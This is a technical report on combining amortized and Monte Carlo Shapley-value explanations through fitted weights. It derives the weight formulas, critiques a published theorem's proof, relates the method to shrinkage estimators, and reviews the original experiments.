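The weighted average can be closer to the exact values than either estimate is. In the three-feature game, where the exact values are (7, 5, 1), suppose the network predicts (8, 4, 1) and one random order gives (4, 6, 3). Their squared errors are 2 and 14. With $\lambda=0.75$, the combined explanation is (7, 4.5, 1.5), which has a squared error of 0.5. The network's value for feature 1 is too high and the sampled value is too low, so these errors cancel. The errors for feature 2 partly cancel.

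As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the combined explanation moves along a straight line from $M$ to $A$. The best weight gives the point on that line closest to $T$, and some error remains unless $T$ lies on the line.

If both explanations satisfy efficiency, so does the combination. Both sets of attributions then sum to $v(D)-v(\emptyset)$, and

$$\sum_i G_i=\lambda\,[v(D)-v(\emptyset)]+(1-\lambda)\,[v(D)-v(\emptyset)]=v(D)-v(\emptyset).$$

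If only $M$ satisfies efficiency, the combined total is off by $\lambda$ times the error in $A$'s total. The correction used in FastSHAP removes this error by spreading it evenly across the features. It needs no new evaluations because the Monte Carlo explainer has already computed $v(D)$ and $v(\emptyset)$. The correction changes $A$, so it should come before fitting the weights.

### Deriving the best weight

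Finding the best weight would require the target, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the reference estimate $R$, a separate Monte Carlo explanation of each calibration input. Let $Q$ be a group of calibration inputs that will share one weight. The aim is to minimize

$$F(\lambda)=\sum_{x\in Q}\lVert \lambda A+(1-\lambda)M-R\rVert^2.$$

The expression inside the norm equals $(M-R)-\lambda(M-A)$. Expanding the square gives

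$$F(\lambda)=\sum\lVert M-R\rVert^2-2\lambda\sum\langle M-R,\,M-A\rangle+\lambda^2\sum\lVert M-A\rVert^2,$$

where $\langle a,b\rangle$ is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The derivative is

$$F'(\lambda)=-2\sum\langle M-R,\,M-A\rangle+2\lambda\sum\lVert M-A\rVert^2.$$

Setting it to zero gives Theorem 1:

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{\sum\langle M-R,\,M-A\rangle}{\sum\lVert A-M\rVert^2}.$$

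This is a minimum because $F$ is a parabola that opens upward, unless $A$ and $M$ agree on every input in the group, in which case all weights give the same explanation. Using a weight $\lambda$ instead of $\hat\lambda$ raises $F$ by $(\lambda-\hat\lambda)^2\sum\lVert A-M\rVert^2$.

Here is the calculation for three invented calibration inputs:

| Input | A | M | R | ⟨M − R, M − A⟩ | ‖A − M‖² | Best weight |
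|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8, 4, 1) | (4, 6, 3) | (7.5, 5.5, 0) | 21 | 24 | 0.875 |
| 2 | (1, 3, 3) | (3, 3, 1) | (3.5, 2.5, 1) | −1 | 8 | −0.125 |
| 3 | (5, 0, 1) | (3, 2, 1) | (4, 1, 1) | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| All | | | | 24 | 40 | 0.6 |

For input 1, $M-R$ is (−3.5, 0.5, 3) and $M-A$ is (−4, 2, 2), so the dot product is 14 + 1 + 6 = 21. The shared weight of 0.6 is an average of the three separate weights, with each input counted in proportion to $\lVert A-M\rVert^2$, so the inputs on which the two explanations disagree most have the most influence on it.

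The total squared distance from $R$ is 24 for the Monte Carlo explanations, 16 for the amortized ones and 9.6 for the combination. But on input 2, where $M$ was already close to $R$, the combination increases the squared distance from 0.5 to 4.58.

### Why inputs share weights in bins

Computing a separate weight for an input requires a reference estimate for that input. A new input has none, and if the program did compute one, averaging it with $M$ would usually work better than using it to set the weight. The weight therefore has to depend on information already available about the new input.

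Monteiro Paes and colleagues set the weight using the uncertainty score. They divide the score's range into bins at quantiles of the calibration scores, then fit and store one weight per bin. A new input gets the weight of the bin that contains its score. Bins with higher scores should normally give the amortized explanation less weight, because it is less accurate there. The last bin needs to have no upper limit. In the published definition, it ends just below the highest calibration score, so a new input with a higher score would have no weight.

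Only inputs above the coverage threshold need weights, which at 80 percent coverage means 200 of 1,000 calibration inputs. On UCI-Adult, computing $M$ by KernelSHAP with 32 coalitions and $R$ by permutation sampling with 12 orders takes 177 evaluations per input, or 35,400 in total. This computation happens once, and the total does not depend on the number of bins.

If the bins are too wide, inputs that need different weights must share one. Suppose half of the inputs in a bin have a best weight of 0.8 and an average $\lVert A-M\rVert^2$ of 5, while the other half have a best weight of 0.2 and an average of 20. Their shared weight is (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20)/25 = 0.32. Compared with separate weights, this raises the mean squared error by 1.15 in the first half and 0.29 in the second.

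If the bins are too narrow, each weight depends heavily on which inputs happen to be in the calibration set. In the table, leaving out input 1 changes the shared weight from 0.6 to 0.1875. In *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (2026), weights for combining experimental results overfit in a similar way when they are estimated by sample splitting, and a pooled version of the estimator corrects this. For explanations, one could choose the number of bins by fitting the weights on part of the calibration data and measuring the distance to $R$ on the rest.

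The score predicts the error of $A$ but not necessarily that of $M$, and narrower bins cannot fix this either. Suppose two inputs have the same score, but the value function is additive for one and has strong interactions for the other. Permutation sampling is exact for the first input, so the weight on $A$ should be 0 there, while the second input may need a large weight.

### How accurate the reference has to be

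The reference estimate has sampling error of its own. If $R=T+e$, the numerator of Theorem 1 for one input is

$$\langle M-R,\,M-A\rangle=\langle M-T,\,M-A\rangle-\langle e,\,M-A\rangle.$$

If $e$ has mean zero and is independent of $M$ and $A$, the last term is zero on average. The denominator does not contain $R$. A noisy reference therefore gives, on average, the same weight as the exact target would, so $R$ can use as few evaluations as $M$. In the published version of their paper, Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that $R$ does not have to take more computation. They used 12 orders for $R$ on every dataset, the same number as for $M$ in their main text experiments.

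Noise in $R$ still makes the fitted weight vary. Let $\lambda_T$ be the weight that the formula gives with $T$ in place of $R$, and suppose the expected squared error of $R$ is at most $V_R$ for each input. If the errors are independent across inputs, then for given $M$ and $A$,

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(\hat\lambda-\lambda_T)^2\bigr]\le\frac{V_R}{\sum\lVert A-M\rVert^2}.$$

Multiplying by $\sum\lVert A-M\rVert^2$ gives the resulting increase in total squared error. This increase is at most $V_R$ for the whole bin, or $V_R/|Q|$ per input, where $|Q|$ is the number of inputs in the bin. For the three-feature game with 12 orders, $V_R$ is about 1.83. With 100 inputs in the bin, noise in the reference therefore adds at most about 0.018 to the expected squared error of each explanation.

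The independence of $R$ from $M$ matters much more than the accuracy of $R$. If the program reuses $M$ as $R$, then $M-R=0$, the numerator is zero and every bin gets a weight of 0, so the program never uses the amortized explanation, however good it is. The same happens if two supposedly separate runs use the same random seed and draw the same orders. Partial reuse also causes a large error. If $R$ averages the 12 orders from $M$ with 12 new ones, the fitted weight is exactly half of what the new orders alone would have given.

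The opposite failure occurs if the network has memorized $R$. Then $A=R$, the numerator equals the denominator, and the weight is 1. The calibration inputs must therefore be ones the network was not trained on. A biased reference can have a similar effect even on new inputs. If the network learned from labels with the same bias and predicts their average, $R$ differs from $A$ only by random noise, and the expected weight is again 1. Permutation sampling avoids this because it is unbiased.

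When $M$ and $R$ are independent runs with the same number of orders, the program can also swap their roles and use both versions of the calculation. Adding the two numerators and the two denominators gives

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{\sum\lVert M-R\rVert^2}{\sum\bigl(\lVert M-A\rVert^2+\lVert R-A\rVert^2\bigr)}.$$

This takes no additional model evaluations, and the resulting weight is never negative.

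### Theorem 2

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also give a guarantee for the fitted weight. They compare it with $\lambda^{\text{opt}}$, the weight between 0 and 1 that would bring the combined explanations of the same calibration inputs closest to the target. Let

$$\mu=\mathbb E\lVert M-A\rVert^2,\qquad \mu^*=\mathbb E\lVert R-T\rVert^2.$$

The theorem assumes that $\mu>0$, that the lengths of the vectors $M$, $A$ and $T$ are always below $Cd$ for some constant $C$, and that $\varepsilon>\sqrt{5\mu^*}/\mu$. It then states that

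$$\Pr\bigl[\,|\hat\lambda-\lambda^{\text{opt}}|>\varepsilon\,\bigr]\le \exp\Bigl(-\frac{\mu^2|Q|}{4Cd}\Bigr)+\exp\Bigl(-\frac{\mu^4\varepsilon^4|Q|}{400\,Cd}\Bigr).$$

For fixed $\mu$, $C$ and $\varepsilon$, the number of calibration inputs needed grows in proportion to the number of features. Halving $\varepsilon$ requires a more accurate reference and, when the second term dominates, 16 times as many inputs.

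These requirements are hard to meet. Suppose every input in a bin is like the three-feature game, the network predicts (8, 4, 1), and $M$ and $R$ use 12 orders each. Then $\mu$ is 3.83 and $\mu^*$ is 1.83, so the theorem applies only for $\varepsilon$ above 0.79, on a scale from 0 to 1. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the reference would need 749 orders. With $Cd=11.2$, just above the largest possible length of $M$, the bin would need about 620,000 inputs for 95 percent confidence.

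Assuming independent errors gives a much more favourable result. With 12 orders and 100 inputs, the typical error of the weight is at most about 0.07. This is because independent errors on different inputs largely cancel, while the proof of Theorem 2 uses only the size of the reference errors.

### Problems with the theorem and its proof

Theorem 2 is false as stated, because the fitted weight can be any real number while $\lambda^{\text{opt}}$ must lie between 0 and 1. If a bin contains only copies of input 2 from the table and $R$ equals the target exactly, the fitted weight is −0.125 and $\lambda^{\text{opt}}$ is 0, however many copies there are. But the theorem with $\varepsilon=0.1$ implies that the probability of such a difference approaches zero as the bin grows. The error comes from the proof's formula for $\lambda^{\text{opt}}$, which omits the restriction to values between 0 and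 1.

The remedy is to replace a negative fitted weight with 0 and a weight above 1 with 1. Since $F$ is a parabola, this gives the best weight between 0 and 1. Restricting two numbers in this way also never moves them farther apart.

Other errors affect the constants. The first step of the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that the average of $\lVert M-A\rVert^2$ is unlikely to be far below $\mu$, which requires an upper limit on $\lVert M-A\rVert^2$. The proof uses

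$$\lVert M-A\rVert^2\le\lVert M\rVert+\lVert A\rVert\le 2Cd,$$

with a square on the left but none on the right. Input 1 is a counterexample, since the left side is 24 and the sum of the lengths is 7.8 + 9 = 16.8. The correct limit is $(\lVert M\rVert+\lVert A\rVert)^2\le 4C^2d^2$. The proof also divides by this limit where Hoeffding's inequality requires its square. With both corrections, the first term of the bound becomes

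$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac{\mu^2|Q|}{32\,C^4d^4}\Bigr).$$

The second step repeats both mistakes. It is meant to show that the average of $\lVert R-T\rVert^2$ is small, but its formulas contain $T-A$, which the assumption about $\mu^*$ does not limit. With $T-A$ replaced by $R-T$ and the norms corrected, this step also depends on $d^4$, so the number of inputs needed could grow with the fourth power of the number of features. It may grow more slowly, because attribution vectors do not always get longer as features are added. For example, nonnegative attributions that sum to 1 have a length of at most 1 for any $d$.

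The last problem is in the step that combines these results, which claims that

$$\Bigl|\sum\langle R-T,\,M-A\rangle\Bigr|\le\Bigl(\sum\lVert R-T\rVert^2\,\lVert M-A\rVert^2\Bigr)^{1/2}.$$

This fails for two inputs if $R-T$ and $M-A$ are the same vector of length 1 for both, because the left side is 2 and the right side is $\sqrt2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which the proof cites, has two separate sums on the right. Using it correctly gives

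$$|\hat\lambda-\lambda_T|\le\sqrt{\frac{\sum\lVert R-T\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert M-A\rVert^2}}.$$

This bound holds even if $R$ is biased or depends on $M$. It supports the theorem's main idea that an accurate reference gives a nearly optimal weight, but the published constants are not a sound basis for choosing the size of the calibration set. Both the theorem and these corrections concern only the calibration inputs, so they do not bound how far the fitted weight is from the best one for new inputs.

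### Shrinkage toward a guess

Monteiro Paes and colleagues took the form of the combination from shrinkage estimators, which move an estimate toward a guess. They cite two 1981 papers by the statistician H. H. Lemmer. Lemmer (1983), in *Vooraf toetskrimpskatters*, wrote the estimator as

$$k\hat\theta+(1-k)\theta_0,\qquad 0\le k\le1,$$

where $\hat\theta$ is an unbiased estimate of a single quantity and $\theta_0$ is the guess. The weight on the guess, $1-k$, expresses the user's confidence in it and corresponds to $\lambda$. Lemmer's user chooses this number instead of fitting it to data. With equal weights, an exact guess reduces the mean squared error to a quarter, but a guess more than 1.73 standard errors from the truth increases it. For protection, Lemmer proposed using the guess only if a significance test does not reject it.

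The weight can also depend continuously on how far the estimate is from the guess. Hawkins and Han (1989), in *A Minimum Average Risk Approach to Shrinkage Estimators of the Normal Mean*, studied a general class of such rules for a single mean. The best-known rule of this kind for several quantities is the James–Stein estimator of 1961. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, describe a version that shrinks toward "any initial guess". If $M$ consists of $d\ge3$ independent, normally distributed estimates with the same known variance $\sigma^2$, and $A$ is the guess, the weight on the guess is

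$$\lambda_{\text{JS}}=\frac{(d-2)\,\sigma^2}{\lVert M-A\rVert^2}.$$

The James–Stein denominator is the same as in Theorem 1, but for a single input. If $M$ is unbiased and independent of $A$, the expected numerator in Theorem 1 is the expected squared error of $M$, here $d\sigma^2$. James–Stein uses $d-2$ instead of $d$ because the same random $M$ appears in both the weight and the average. James–Stein needs no reference, calibration data or bins.

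Suppose there are 12 features and $\sigma^2=0.01$, so $M$ has an expected squared error of 0.12. If $\lVert M-A\rVert^2$ is 0.25, the weight on $A$ is 0.4. If $\lVert M-A\rVert^2$ is 0.08, the weight is 1.25, which would move the result past $A$. The positive-part version limits the weight to 1, and Efron and Morris cite proofs that this lowers the expected error whatever the true values are.

The expected squared error of the James–Stein estimate is at most

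$$\sigma^2\left[d-\frac{(d-2)^2}{d-2+\lVert A-T\rVert^2/\sigma^2}\right].$$

In the example, this limit is 0.02 if the guess is exact. If the guess has a squared error of 0.10, the limit is 0.07, below the error of either explanation alone. As the guess gets worse, the limit approaches 0.12 but never exceeds it. Under its assumptions, James–Stein therefore improves on $M$ for every possible target, while a weight from Theorem 1 is chosen only to reduce the average error in its bin.

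### Where Shapley estimates break the assumptions

Shapley estimates rarely have equal variances or independent errors. In the three-feature game, the contributions from one random order have variances of 10, 10 and 2, and those of features 1 and 2 have a covariance of −9. The variances are unknown, so the program must estimate them from the sampled contributions, and 12 orders give only a rough estimate. An average of 12 contributions may also be far from normally distributed if a feature matters only in rare coalitions.

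If both explanations satisfy efficiency, they have the correct total, so the entries of $M-A$ sum to zero and $d$ features provide only $d-1$ independent directions. The three-feature game has two, which is too few for James–Stein. Efron and Morris had a similar constraint in data on infection rates in 36 cities and ignored it for simplicity. Ignoring it makes little difference with 36 values, but it matters with four or five features.

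The assumption that the guess does not depend on the random sample in $M$ does hold, because the network is trained before the program draws that sample.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the total squared error. According to Efron and Morris, shrinkage can multiply the expected error for a single component by as much as $d/4$, which is three for 12 features. They used the method to predict the batting averages of 18 players from each player's first 45 at bats, shrinking toward the group average. The total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01 on their transformed scale. But Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter, had started at .400, and shrinkage lowered his estimate to .290. He batted .346 over the rest of the season, close to the .351 they estimated when they limited how far shrinkage could move any one estimate.

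Using one $\lambda$ for all features carries the same risk. The amortized explainer missed "not amazing" in the pizza review, so a positive weight on its explanation reduces the credit those words get from sampling. Limiting how much each feature's attribution can change would help, but the attributions would then need another efficiency correction.

### Combining biased and unbiased estimates

Green and Strawderman extended James–Stein in 1991 to a guess that is itself an estimate with an unknown bias. *Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation* (2024), a review of methods for combining studies of treatment effects, explains that their rule shrinks the unbiased estimate toward the possibly biased one. The usual constant is the number of parameters minus 2. For equal variances, the case that *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates* (2023)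 attributes to the 1991 paper, the rule in the notation used here is

$$A+\left(1-\frac{(d-2)\,\sigma^2}{\lVert M-A\rVert^2}\right)_{\!+}(M-A),$$

where the plus sign replaces a negative factor with zero. This is the positive-part James–Stein estimate with the amortized explanation as the guess. The bias of $A$ does not have to be known, because a large bias tends to increase $\lVert M-A\rVert^2$ and so reduces the weight on $A$.

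According to *Designing Experiments Toward Shrinkage Estimation* (2022), such rules are meant to guarantee a lower expected error than the unbiased estimate alone. That paper's estimator shrinks each component separately, and shrinks less precise components more. This would suit Shapley estimates, whose variances differ between features. But with a different weight for each feature, the attributions no longer sum to the correct total, so they too would need an efficiency correction.

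*Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators* (2020) derives weights by minimizing an unbiased estimate of the error, which can be computed without knowing the true values. The same approach could replace the reference estimate for explanations. If $M$ is unbiased and independent of $A$, and $V(x)$ is its expected squared error, then for a fixed $\lambda$ the expected squared error of the combination equals the expected value of

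$$\lambda^2\lVert M-A\rVert^2+(1-2\lambda)\,V(x).$$

Adding this up over a bin and minimizing it gives

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{\sum \hat V(x)}{\sum\lVert M-A\rVert^2},$$

where $\hat V(x)$ is the sum of the squared standard errors of the attributions in $M$. Without a separate reference, calibration on UCI-Adult with 12 orders would take 145 evaluations per input instead of 290. The formula is less suitable for KernelSHAP with 32 coalitions, which is biased and has no equally simple variance estimate. An independent, unbiased reference works in that case too, because the numerator in Theorem 1 then has the correct expected value even if $M$ is biased.

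## When the combination is more accurate than either part

Averaging two explanations helps when their errors partly cancel. How much it helps depends on three quantities:

$$V=\mathbb E\lVert M-T\rVert^2,\qquad B=\mathbb E\lVert A-T\rVert^2,\qquad C=\mathbb E\langle M-T,\,A-T\rangle.$$

$V$ and $B$ are the mean squared errors of the Monte Carlo and amortized explanations, and $C$ is the mean inner product of their errors. $C$ is positive if the errors tend to point in the same direction and negative if they tend to point in opposite directions. All three are averages over the inputs and the random samples in $M$.

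### Deriving the best weight from the errors

In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger (1969) analysed the same problem for two forecasts of a single number. The derivation below extends their analysis to attribution vectors and does not appear in *Selective Explanations*.

The error of the combination is $\lambda(A-T)+(1-\lambda)(M-T)$. Squaring it and taking the average gives

$$J(\lambda)=\lambda^2B+(1-\lambda)^2V+2\lambda(1-\lambda)C.$$

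The derivative is $2\lambda(V+B-2C)-2(V-C)$. Setting it to zero gives the best weight, and substituting that weight into $J$ gives the resulting error:

$$\lambda^*=\frac{V-C}{V+B-2C},\qquad J(\lambda^*)=\frac{VB-C^2}{V+B-2C}.$$

The denominator equals $\mathbb E\lVert M-A\rVert^2$, so it is positive unless the two explanations are always equal. Theorem 1 estimates this same weight from calibration data.

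Subtracting the combined error from $V$ and from $B$ shows how much the combination gains over each part:

$$V-J(\lambda^*)=\frac{(V-C)^2}{V+B-2C},\qquad B-J(\lambda^*)=\frac{(B-C)^2}{V+B-2C}.$$

Both gains are positive unless $C$ equals $V$ or $B$. If $C=V$, the best weight is 0 and the combination is $M$. If $C=B$, the best weight is 1 and the combination is $A$. Combining $M$ and $A$ also gains nothing if they always agree.

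The best weight lies strictly between 0 and 1 when $C$ is smaller than both $V$ and $B$. It is negative if $C$ exceeds $V$, and above 1 if $C$ exceeds $B$.

### Uncorrelated errors

If $M$ is unbiased and uses fresh samples, $C$ is exactly zero. For a given input, $A-T$ is a fixed vector and $M-T$ averages to zero, so their inner product averages to zero as well. This holds for permutation sampling even if $A$ learned from permutation-sampling labels, as long as $M$ draws new orders. The formulas then become

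$$\lambda^*=\frac{V}{V+B},\qquad J(\lambda^*)=\frac{VB}{V+B}.$$

The combination is therefore more accurate than either part whenever both have some error. Its error is smaller than that of $M$ by the fraction $\lambda^*$ and smaller than that of $A$ by the fraction $1-\lambda^*$. The gain over the better part is largest when $V=B$, where the combination has half the error of either part.

In the three-feature game, one random order has an expected squared error of 22, so averaging two independent orders gives $V=11$. Suppose the amortized explanation is (9, 2, 2). The exact values are (7, 5, 1), so the amortized errors are 2, −3 and 1, and $B=4+9+1=14$. With $C=0$, the best weight on the amortized explanation is 11/25 = 0.44, and the combined error is 154/25 = 6.16.

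Another way to describe the gain is to ask how many extra orders the amortized explanation is worth. With $m$ orders, $V=22/m$, and the combined error is

$$\frac{22}{m+22/B}.$$

Here $22/B$ is about 1.57, so adding the amortized explanation improves accuracy as much as sampling about 1.57 more orders. This is a large gain when only two orders have been sampled, but a small one when fifty have.

An uncertainty score can increase the gain by separating inputs with different errors. Suppose $V$ is 11 for every input, but $B$ is 2 for half of them and 26 for the other half. The average $B$ is still 14, so a single weight of 0.44 gives an average error of 6.16. If the score separates the halves perfectly, the best weights are 0.85 for the first half and 0.30 for the second, and the average error falls to 4.71.

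### Errors in the same direction

If $M$ is biased, its errors may be related to those of $A$. The table shows what happens as $C$ rises when $V=0.04$ and $B=0.06$:

| C | Best weight | Error | Error with the weight kept between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.0375 | 0.0375 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.045 | −0.5 | 0.0375 | 0.04 |

With uncorrelated errors, the combination removes 40 percent of the error of $M$. With $C=0.03$, it removes only about 6 percent. This could happen if both explanations have the same bias, with a squared length of 0.03, and their errors are otherwise uncorrelated. Averaging leaves the shared bias unchanged and reduces only the remaining errors, 0.01 in $M$ and 0.03 in $A$, which combine to 0.0075.

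With $C=0.045$, the best weight on $A$ is negative, so the combination moves away from $A$. This makes sense if $A$ has the same kind of error as $M$, only larger. For example, if the exact value is 10, but $M$ gives 11 and $A$ gives 12, then a weight of −0.5 gives 10.5. But a negative weight is risky when $C$ is uncertain. If $C$ is really 0.04, a weight of −0.5 gives an error of 0.045, which is 0.005 more than using $M$ alone. Replacing negative weights with 0 avoids this risk but gives up the 0.0025 reduction in error possible if $C$ is 0.045.

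### What the fitted weight does and does not guarantee

On the calibration inputs, the combination does at least as well as either explanation alone by the measure used to fit the weight, which is the distance to the reference $R$. This is because weights of 0 and 1 return $M$ and $A$ unchanged, and the fitted weight is the best of all possible weights. The guarantee does not extend to the distance to the target. For example, if $M$ and $R$ happen to be computed from the same orders, the fitted weight is 0 even when $A$ is much closer to the target.

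The weight is optimal on average for new inputs from the same distribution if the calibration data give the right values of $V$, $B$ and $C$. Schmittlein, Kim and Morrison (1990) point out that the optimal formula for combining forecasts likewise assumes known variances and covariances, but in practice forecasters must estimate them, usually from earlier forecasts.

The weight does not have to be very accurate. The combination is more accurate than $M$ for any positive weight below $2\lambda^*$, and more accurate than $A$ for any weight between $2\lambda^*-1$ and 1. In the example with $\lambda^*=0.44$, any weight between 0 and 0.88 beats both, and equal weights give an error of 6.25, close to the minimum of 6.16. With uncorrelated errors, equal weights beat both parts whenever the larger error is less than three times the smaller.

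The combination is not guaranteed to be more accurate than both parts for a single explanation. In the three-feature game, there are 36 equally likely ways to draw two random orders. With a weight of 0.44 on (9, 2, 2), the combination is more accurate than both parts in only 10 of them. It is worse than $M$ in 18 and worse than $A$ in the other 8. It still has the lowest average error because it avoids the largest errors. The squared error of $M$ can be as high as 26, but the combination's never exceeds 18.7.

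The combination can also have a higher expected error than $M$ for a particular kind of input. With a weight of 0.44, this happens when $A$'s squared error is more than about 3.5 times $M$'s expected squared error. A change in the data can have the same effect. If $B$ rises from 14 to 60 and $V$ stays at 11, the old weight gives an error of 15.1, compared with 11 for $M$ alone. Refitting the weight to 0.15 would reduce the error to 9.3.

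Comparing $M$ with $A$, as in the spot checks on covered inputs, would reveal such a change. The comparison needs no further evaluations here, because the program already has both explanations for every input that gets extra computation. In the example, the average of $\lVert M-A\rVert^2$ would rise from 25 to 71.

### The 2024 experiments

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared two ways of handling inputs with high uncertainty scores. The first replaced the amortized explanation with the Monte Carlo one, and the second used a weighted average of the two. They varied the share of inputs that got extra computation from 0 to 100 percent and measured the mean squared error over all test inputs.

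| Dataset | Monte Carlo explainer | More accurate alone | Effect of using M alone | Effect of the weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI-Adult | KernelSHAP, 32 coalitions | M | lower error | lower error than M alone |
| Yelp | permutation sampling, 12 orders | M | lower error | lower error than M alone |
| UCI-News | KernelSHAP, 32 coalitions | A | higher error | lower error |
| Toxigen | permutation sampling, 12 orders | A | higher error | lower error |

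On the pizza review, the selective explanation reduced the mean squared error from 0.31 to 0.07 and gave credit to the words "not amazing".

$M$ unsurprisingly performed poorly on UCI-News, because a regression on 32 coalitions does not have enough data to determine 58 coefficients, one for each feature. A larger budget might well have made $M$ the more accurate explanation there. On Toxigen, $M$ used the same method and number of orders as the labels that trained $A$, so $A$ was more accurate than fresh labels of the same kind. This agrees with Covert and colleagues' finding that training can average out label noise.

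The formula implies an improvement on both text datasets, because permutation sampling is unbiased and its errors are therefore uncorrelated with those of $A$. The experiments add evidence that the improvement holds in practice, with weights fitted to at most 1,000 calibration inputs and a reference of only 12 orders. The tabular results suggest that any bias in KernelSHAP was too small to remove the benefit.

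The comparison does not include equal weights or a single fitted weight for all inputs, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from fitting separate weights for each bin of the uncertainty score. The published confidence intervals come from resampling, and the published experiments do not show how much the results vary when the data are split again and the explainers retrained.

Errors in the text targets should not have changed which method had the lowest measured error. If the target's sampling error is independent of both explanations, it adds the same amount to $V$, $B$ and $C$. The best weight then stays the same, and the measured error of every explanation rises by the same amount, so percentage improvements look somewhat smaller than they are.

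### The worst explanations

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also examined the 5 percent of test explanations with the highest squared error, about 50 per dataset. On Yelp, giving extra computation to 20 percent of reviews reduced the mean error of this worst 5 percent by about 30 percent. The reduction was larger on both tabular datasets. The paper's text calls this setting "20% coverage", but its graph shows the share that gets extra computation, so coverage as defined in this report is 80 percent.

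A 30 percent reduction still leaves most of the error in this group. One possible reason is that the uncertainty score misses some of the worst explanations, which then get no extra computation. Another is that all inputs in a bin share one weight, which suits the average input but gives $A$ too much influence on inputs where $A$ is unusually inaccurate.

### Error for a given number of evaluations

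Selective explanations had lower error than ordinary permutation sampling with the same average number of evaluations. The difference was largest on Toxigen. Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that selective explanations with 1,000 evaluations per text were more accurate there than permutation sampling with 50 orders, which took about 6,000 evaluations.

These figures exclude the setup computation. At about 120 evaluations per order, 12-order labels for 2,000 training texts take 2.9 million evaluations. Computing both $M$ and $R$ for all 1,000 calibration texts takes another 2.9 million. Each explanation saves about 5,000 evaluations, so the savings offset these setup evaluations after roughly 1,150 texts, not counting network training.

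The curves for selective explanations were close to those of an oracle. For each text, the oracle was given the errors of permutation sampling with 12, 25 and 50 orders, and it chose among them to get the lowest error within the average budget. Selective explanations therefore use evaluations efficiently, but they may not be close to the best possible result, because the oracle could only choose among Monte Carlo explanations and could not average them with the amortized one.

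In the three-feature game, an oracle that always picks the more accurate of (9, 2, 2) and the average of two random orders has a mean squared error of 8.0. Combining them with a fixed weight of 0.44 lowers the error to 6.16 without any knowledge of the errors, because averaging can cancel errors that remain in both explanations.

### Feature rankings and token removal

The weights minimize squared error, so they could in principle make the feature rankings worse. But Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that the average rank correlation of the weighted explanations was close to or higher than that of $M$ alone in every case they tested.

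Part of the reason is that when both $M$ and $A$ rank one feature above another, so does their weighted average, for any weight between 0 and 1. The combination can therefore change the order only of features on which the two explanations disagree, and it cannot correct an ordering that both get wrong.

On Yelp, extra computation for 20 percent of reviews raised the average rank correlation from 0.2 to more than 0.3. If this average covers all test reviews, the correlations for the selected 20 percent must have risen by more than 0.5 on average. For the worst 5 percent of rankings, the amortized explanations correlated negatively with the target. Extra computation for half of the reviews made this correlation positive.

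An average of 0.3 is still low, but much of the disagreement may be over words with attributions close to zero, so the most important words could still be correct.

A more direct test of whether an explanation identifies the most important words is to remove the tokens with the highest attributions and measure how quickly the classifier's accuracy falls. On both text datasets, accuracy fell faster with selective explanations than with amortized ones, and faster still as more texts got extra computation. On Yelp, extra computation for 60 percent of reviews gave results close to those of the target explanations over the first 30 percent of tokens removed.

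### Diminishing returns from better sampling

Monteiro Paes and colleagues repeated the experiments with different budgets for $M$. For the tabular data, they used 3 to 12 orders or 32 to 256 KernelSHAP coalitions. For text, they used 12 to 50 orders or 128 to 1,024 coalitions. More evaluations made the selective explanations more accurate, but the improvement eventually levelled off, for example with permutation sampling on the tabular datasets.

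The formula for uncorrelated errors predicts this. With the amortized explanation (9, 2, 2), the expected squared errors in the three-feature game are:

| Orders | M alone | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.33 | 4.81 |
| 6 | 3.67 | 2.91 |
| 12 | 1.83 | 1.62 |

The combination starts with a lower error, so it has less to gain from more orders.

Inputs that keep their amortized explanation also limit the overall improvement. At 50 percent coverage on UCI-News, the covered half has an error just below 0.025, so it contributes up to 0.0125 to the overall average. Even if $M$ were exact for every other input, up to 39 percent of the original error of 0.032 would remain. On UCI-Adult, at most 11 percent would remain. Once $M$ is reasonably accurate, lowering the coverage can be better than sampling more for the same inputs.

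### More accurate Monte Carlo explainers

The experiments used ordinary permutation sampling and KernelSHAP. More accurate methods would benefit less from being combined with the amortized explanation. In the three-feature game, pairing each order with its reverse reduces $V$ from 11 to 1.5 with the same number of evaluations. The best weight on (9, 2, 2) then falls from 0.44 to 0.10, and the combined error is 1.35. This is only 10 percent below the error of $M$ alone, compared with a 44 percent reduction without pairing.

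Modern estimators could also reduce the benefit of combining. In tests by Witter and colleagues, Tree MSR had about one-eleventh of the mean error of permutation sampling. If $A$ is as accurate as permutation sampling, combining them cuts the error in half. If Tree MSR replaces permutation sampling and reduces $V$ by a factor of 11, combining it with $A$ removes only about 8 percent of the remaining error.

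The choice of estimator matters even with thousands of evaluations. *ShapleyOG* (2026) introduces an estimator based on Gaussian processes and compares several methods on language, image and tabular models. On a 14-feature explanation task for film reviews, the methods' errors ranged from 0.00023 to 0.017 with 4,096 evaluations.

Amortized explanations may still be useful despite these results. Tree MSR was less accurate than KernelSHAP at the smallest budgets, where an initial guess helps most. More accurate amortized explanations, such as those of ViaSHAP from Alkhatib and colleagues, would also reduce $B$.

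Nobody appears to have tested these newer estimators as $M$ in a selective explanation. Cross-fit Regression MSR is unbiased, so its errors would be uncorrelated with those of $A$. Leverage SHAP and Fumagalli and colleagues' OddSHAP are not guaranteed to be unbiased, so a test of either would also need to estimate $C$.

### Other missing tests and related work

Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test image classifiers or attribution methods other than Shapley values. They also left out generative language models, for which they knew of no amortized explainers. Their training, calibration and test inputs came from the same datasets, so the results do not show how well the method works if the data change after calibration. As of October 2026, the weighted combination does not seem to have a published replication or direct extension.

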